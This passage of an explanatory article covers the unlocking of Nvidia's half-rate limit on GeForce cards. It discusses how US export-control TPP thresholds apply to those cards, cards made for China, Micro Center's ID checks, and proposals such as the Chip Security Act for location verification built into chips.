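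If Nvidia wants to restore the limit, a new driver is the obvious way to try. Its experience with the mining limiter suggests that this would work only on computers whose owners install the update. Gamers need new drivers for new games, but people who use a computer only to run AI models can keep an old driver for years if they accept missing security fixes.

### Used-card prices

No published data show whether the unlock changed the price of used cards. TechSpot discusses the appeal of used RTX 3090 cards but gives no prices from before and after October. A rise would make sense, because the cards became more useful to some buyers at no cost. Buyers who mainly run chatbots would probably pay only a little more, since the unlock doesn't speed up text generation. Measuring the effect would require comparing completed sales of RTX 30 and 40 cards with sales of similar cards that the unlock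 doesn't cover, over the same weeks.

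## Export controls and other rules that depend on chip performance

The United States restricts exports of AI chips partly according to their speed. The unlock makes some cards faster but does not move them into a stricter legal category, because the American formula already uses the rate that GeForce cards reach with FP16 accumulation, which the unlock does not change.

### Total processing performance

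The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule defines a chip's total processing performance, or TPP, as

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per input

The product of the first two factors is the TFLOPS figure from a specification table. Multiplying it by the bit length makes figures for different number formats comparable. A tensor core usually processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without this correction a chip would look twice as powerful in INT8 as in FP16.

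A gaming card comes under the controls at a TPP of 4,800. With FP16 accumulation, the RTX 4090 scores 330.3 × 16 = 5,285. With FP32 accumulation, it would score 165.2 × 16 = 2,643, below the threshold. Whether an exporter needs permission to send the card to China therefore depends on which rate is used to calculate TPP.

The rule's technical notes are fairly clear about how to calculate TPP. The bit length is that of the inputs to the multiplication, so the format of the running total doesn't matter. The rate is the highest "theoretically possible", which is assumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its published material. If a chip has different TPP values in different formats, the highest one counts. Nvidia published the figure of 330.3 teraflops a year before the Bureau wrote the rule, so the RTX 4090 has had a TPP of 5,285 for as long as the measure has applied to it.

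Excluding FP16 accumulation, on the grounds that much AI software doesn't use it, would not change the answer, because the integer formats lead to the same one.

| Arithmetic on the RTX 4090 | Bits per input | TPP with the half-rate limit | TPP without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 with FP16 accumulation | 16 | 5,285 | 5,285 |
| FP16 or BF16 with FP32 accumulation | 16 | 2,643 | 5,285 |
| INT8 | 8 | 5,285 | 5,285 |
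| INT4 | 4 | 5,285 | 5,285 |

The notes also exclude the doubled rates that Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Counting those rates would give the card a TPP above 10,000.

The same reasoning applies to the other unlocked cards. The unlock raises FP32 accumulation only to the speed of FP16 accumulation, so it can't raise a card's TPP.

| Card | TPP |
|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 2080 Ti | 1,821 |
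| GeForce RTX 3090 Ti | 2,560 |
| Workstation RTX A6000 | 2,477 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 5,285 |
| Workstation RTX 6000 Ada | 5,827 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 6,704 |

TPP was a rather poor guide to the difference between GeForce and workstation cards. The RTX 3090 Ti scores slightly higher than the RTX A6000, although before the unlock the A6000 was almost twice as fast at the arithmetic most training uses. The unlock brings the GeForce card's real speed closer to the figure regulators were already using.

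The unlock does increase the amount of useful computing that people in any country can get from cards they already own. If fine-tuning runs 25% to 50% faster, as users of gpu-unlock report, a laboratory with 1,000 RTX 3090 cards has gained the equivalent of 250 to 500 more for that work. Each card would still have only 24 gigabytes of memory and fairly slow connections to other cards, which matter a great deal when training large models. The estimate of 250 to 500 cards is an inference from the speed tests, and nobody has published a count of unlocked cards by country.

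### Why most gaming cards are exempt

Data-centre chips face lower thresholds. The rule also uses their "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This is meant to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 comes under the controls if its density is at least 1.6.

The RTX 3090 Ti's chip measures about 628 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of roughly 4.1. The rule exempts chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" as long as their TPP is below 4,800, but the controls would cover this chip if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff on a later set of rules, describes the same exemption.

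Among GeForce cards in the three unlocked generations, only the RTX 4090 exceeds 4,800. The others are exempt and seem to stay exempt when unlocked, because the test concerns how the manufacturer designed and marketed the chip, not what a later owner does with it. This is an interpretation of the text, and no regulator appears to have ruled on a modified card.

### The rules in late 2026

The 2023 rule took effect that November. It requires a licence to send cards as fast as the RTX 4090 to China, but offers an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for gaming cards above the threshold. Under the exception, the exporter notifies the Bureau and waits for its answer before shipping. *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the result more strictly, as a ban on sending these cards to China.

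The US government has changed the controls repeatedly since then, but they still include TPP. Licence applicants must state the total TPP of each export and calculate it using the same technical notes, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a US trade rules site that last checked them on 26 August 2026.

Other recent changes concern the buyer more than the chip. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau issued guidance that requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers*, a post by the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, reports that Nvidia has since sent staff to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan to check that they exist and that the stated customer is using them.

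The government has also loosened the rules for some much faster chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued terms for licensing sales of the H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to Chinese customers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), exporters must certify that the shipments won't cause a shortage in the United States. The H200 does about 989 TFLOPS in FP16, which makes its TPP about 15,800, three times that of an RTX 4090. A chip's TPP determines whether it needs a licence, but the government can grant one even when the TPP is this high.

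### Gaming cards made for China

Nvidia has designed several GeForce cards around the thresholds. The RTX 4090 D, which it released in China at the end of 2023, has 114 working processor blocks instead of the RTX 4090's 128. At the same official clock speed, that gives a TPP of about 4,707, just below the threshold.

Nvidia seems to have taken a different approach with the next generation. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Reportedly Prepares For a Ban On The GeForce RTX 5090D* says the RTX 5090 D allegedly has the same chip configuration and clock speeds as the ordinary RTX 5090, with other aspects tuned for compliance. Nvidia rated the Chinese card at 2,375 "AI TOPS", compared with 3,352 for the ordinary RTX 5090. Halving 2,375 to remove the speedup for matrices with many zeros, then multiplying by FP4's 4 bits, gives 4,750.

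If Zuhair's description is right, Nvidia met an export threshold by restricting the AI speed of an otherwise identical chip. This case is a closer parallel to chip policy than anything about the RTX 4090. Nvidia has not explained how it restricted the speed, and no unlock exists for the RTX 50 series.

The rule is less clear for a card whose chip could run faster than the manufacturer claims. It uses the highest rate theoretically possible, and assumes that this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims. The two are identical for the RTX 4090 because Nvidia publishes the full rate. For a chip that could exceed its claimed rate, they might differ, and the technical notes do not specify which one to use.

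Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 5090 D in 2025, expecting new American restrictions. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* reports that its successor, the RTX 5090 D V2, came out that August with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. TPP does not include memory, so Nvidia must have made the cut to meet some requirement other than the 2023 formula.

China then stopped granting import permits for the card on 15 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia had marketed the card to gamers and animators, but Chinese AI companies had been buying it because they couldn't get H200 chips. A label such as "gaming card" is evidently a poor guide to how buyers use the product, even though the American exemption depends on that label.

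### Identity checks for RTX 5090 buyers

At the start of October 2026, a few weeks before the unlock made the news, export rules began to affect some shoppers in the United States. *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) reported that the retailer Micro Center was asking RTX 5090 buyers to show identification and sign a declaration that the card would stay in the country.

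The form requires the buyer's full legal name, address, phone number, email address and government photo ID. The buyer must also state where the card will be installed, what it is for and, if someone else will use it, who that person is. According to 凤凰网, the form prohibits all exports, and the shop refuses to sell to anyone who intends to export, resell or transfer the card.

The evidence for this is thin. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* traces the story to one Reddit user who had bought a ready-made computer containing the card at the chain's shop in Tustin, California. Another person recalled filling in a longer form at a different retailer the previous summer. Micro Center had not commented by 3 October, and it is unclear how many of its shops use the form.

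No federal rule seems to require Micro Center's ID checks. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) explains that the paperwork follows government guidance on preventing diversion, the sending of goods to a buyer or country other than the declared one. Retailers have reason to be careful, since 凤凰网 mentions charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia hardware worth $2.5 billion.

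The form apparently doesn't record the card's serial number, so investigators who later found an RTX 5090 abroad couldn't use the form alone to trace it to a particular buyer. The check may still deter people who would have to lie in writing under their own name. The check is unrelated to the half-rate limit, but it applies to a card whose TPP is well above 4,800 at Nvidia's published rate and would be only 3,352 if the slower rate counted.

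### Proposals for controls inside the chip

Paperwork and customs checks can't track a chip after it reaches a dishonest buyer. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want chips to have built-in features that help enforce the rules, by verifying the chip's location or blocking some kinds of work without permission.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential version of this idea in January 2024. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argue that many chips already have most of the necessary functions. Phones use them to block unauthorised software, and cloud companies use them to confirm that nobody has tampered with their servers. But the report warns that existing versions would need much stronger security before a government could rely on them against a determined owner with physical access to the chip.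 It recommends introducing the controls in stages, starting where owners have less reason to attack them.

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published a paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues in the same month. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* considers two designs. In "offline licensing", a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which the owner would have to renew. In the "fixed set" design, a chip could exchange data quickly only with a small group of chosen chips, so a buyer couldn't assemble thousands into a supercomputer. The aim, according to the paper's subtitle, is to exempt chips with these features from the export controls that TPP triggers. Both designs need hardware that resists tampering by its owner, which Kulp and colleagues treat as part of the engineering problem.

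Nvidia has opposed compulsory controls of this kind. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company post that kill switches and back doors in chips would create permanent weaknesses that hackers could exploit. He distinguished them from optional software that the owner controls. The half-rate limit shows that Nvidia is willing to sell chips with restrictions the owner didn't ask for, although it is not a kill switch, since nobody can operate it remotely.

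#### The Chip Security Act

Congress has concentrated on where chips are located. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips of the covered types. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone has diverted the chips.

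That mechanism is defined broadly as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's premises would be enough. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, statements by the company, and location signals from the chip, known as pings. The Commerce Department would choose among them.

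A server at a known location can work out the farthest away a chip could be by pinging it and timing the reply, which only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, and the chip needs time to reply, so the real distance is shorter. The method is often precise enough to confirm which country the chip is in, but not which building.

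The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could build the tracking feature, according to Newsroom America's account of an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. Even if Foster is right that Nvidia could build the feature, that doesn't establish how well it would work against an owner who wanted to hide a chip.

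Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, instead criticises the bill as too weak. Rehman argues that a dishonest owner can prepare for periodic inspections, so they should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline much too long because AI is advancing so quickly.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

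On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) calls this the last approval the three bills needed to join the package, and Faisal expected the text within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports only that Scott had signalled support for the first time. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

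### Does the unlock count against these proposals?

Krause, in *GeForce RTX 20, 30 & 40*, an article on the German site ComputerBase, reports that the unlocking tools lift Nvidia's limit by changing registers in the graphics chip. On the RTX 2080 Ti, the limit lasted eight years before the tools removed it from cards that Nvidia had long since sold. This suggests that a limit set in a register that software can change may not last as long as the chip. Krause is writing about graphics cards, so applying this to export controls is an inference.

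One argument is that the unlock is weak evidence about controls designed from the start to resist an attacker, because Nvidia's limit probably had a different purpose. Nvidia printed the lower rate in its own specifications, as Tom's Hardware points out, and Olšan thinks the limit was probably market segmentation. Such a limit doesn't have to stop everyone. It succeeds if most companies would rather pay for a workstation card than run unofficial low-level software on hundreds of machines. Applying this argument to policy is again an inference.

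The second argument is mostly right about the half-rate limit, but it doesn't remove the worry completely. Nvidia did design its Lite Hash Rate mining limiter to resist removal, and that limiter lasted little more than a year. Independent developers lifted the half-rate limit, whereas a government trying to restrict military computing has to consider opponents with far more money. CNAS and RAND took this into account well before the unlock, so both treat security against the owner as unfinished work.

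The comparison also fits offline licensing better than location checks. Offline licensing, like the half-rate limit, restricts what a chip does while its owner has it. A location check gives somebody outside evidence of where the chip is, without restricting it, and that person can react when the evidence stops coming. An owner can run an RTX 3090 at full speed at home without anyone else knowing, but a missing reply from an exported chip would give inspectors a reason to visit.
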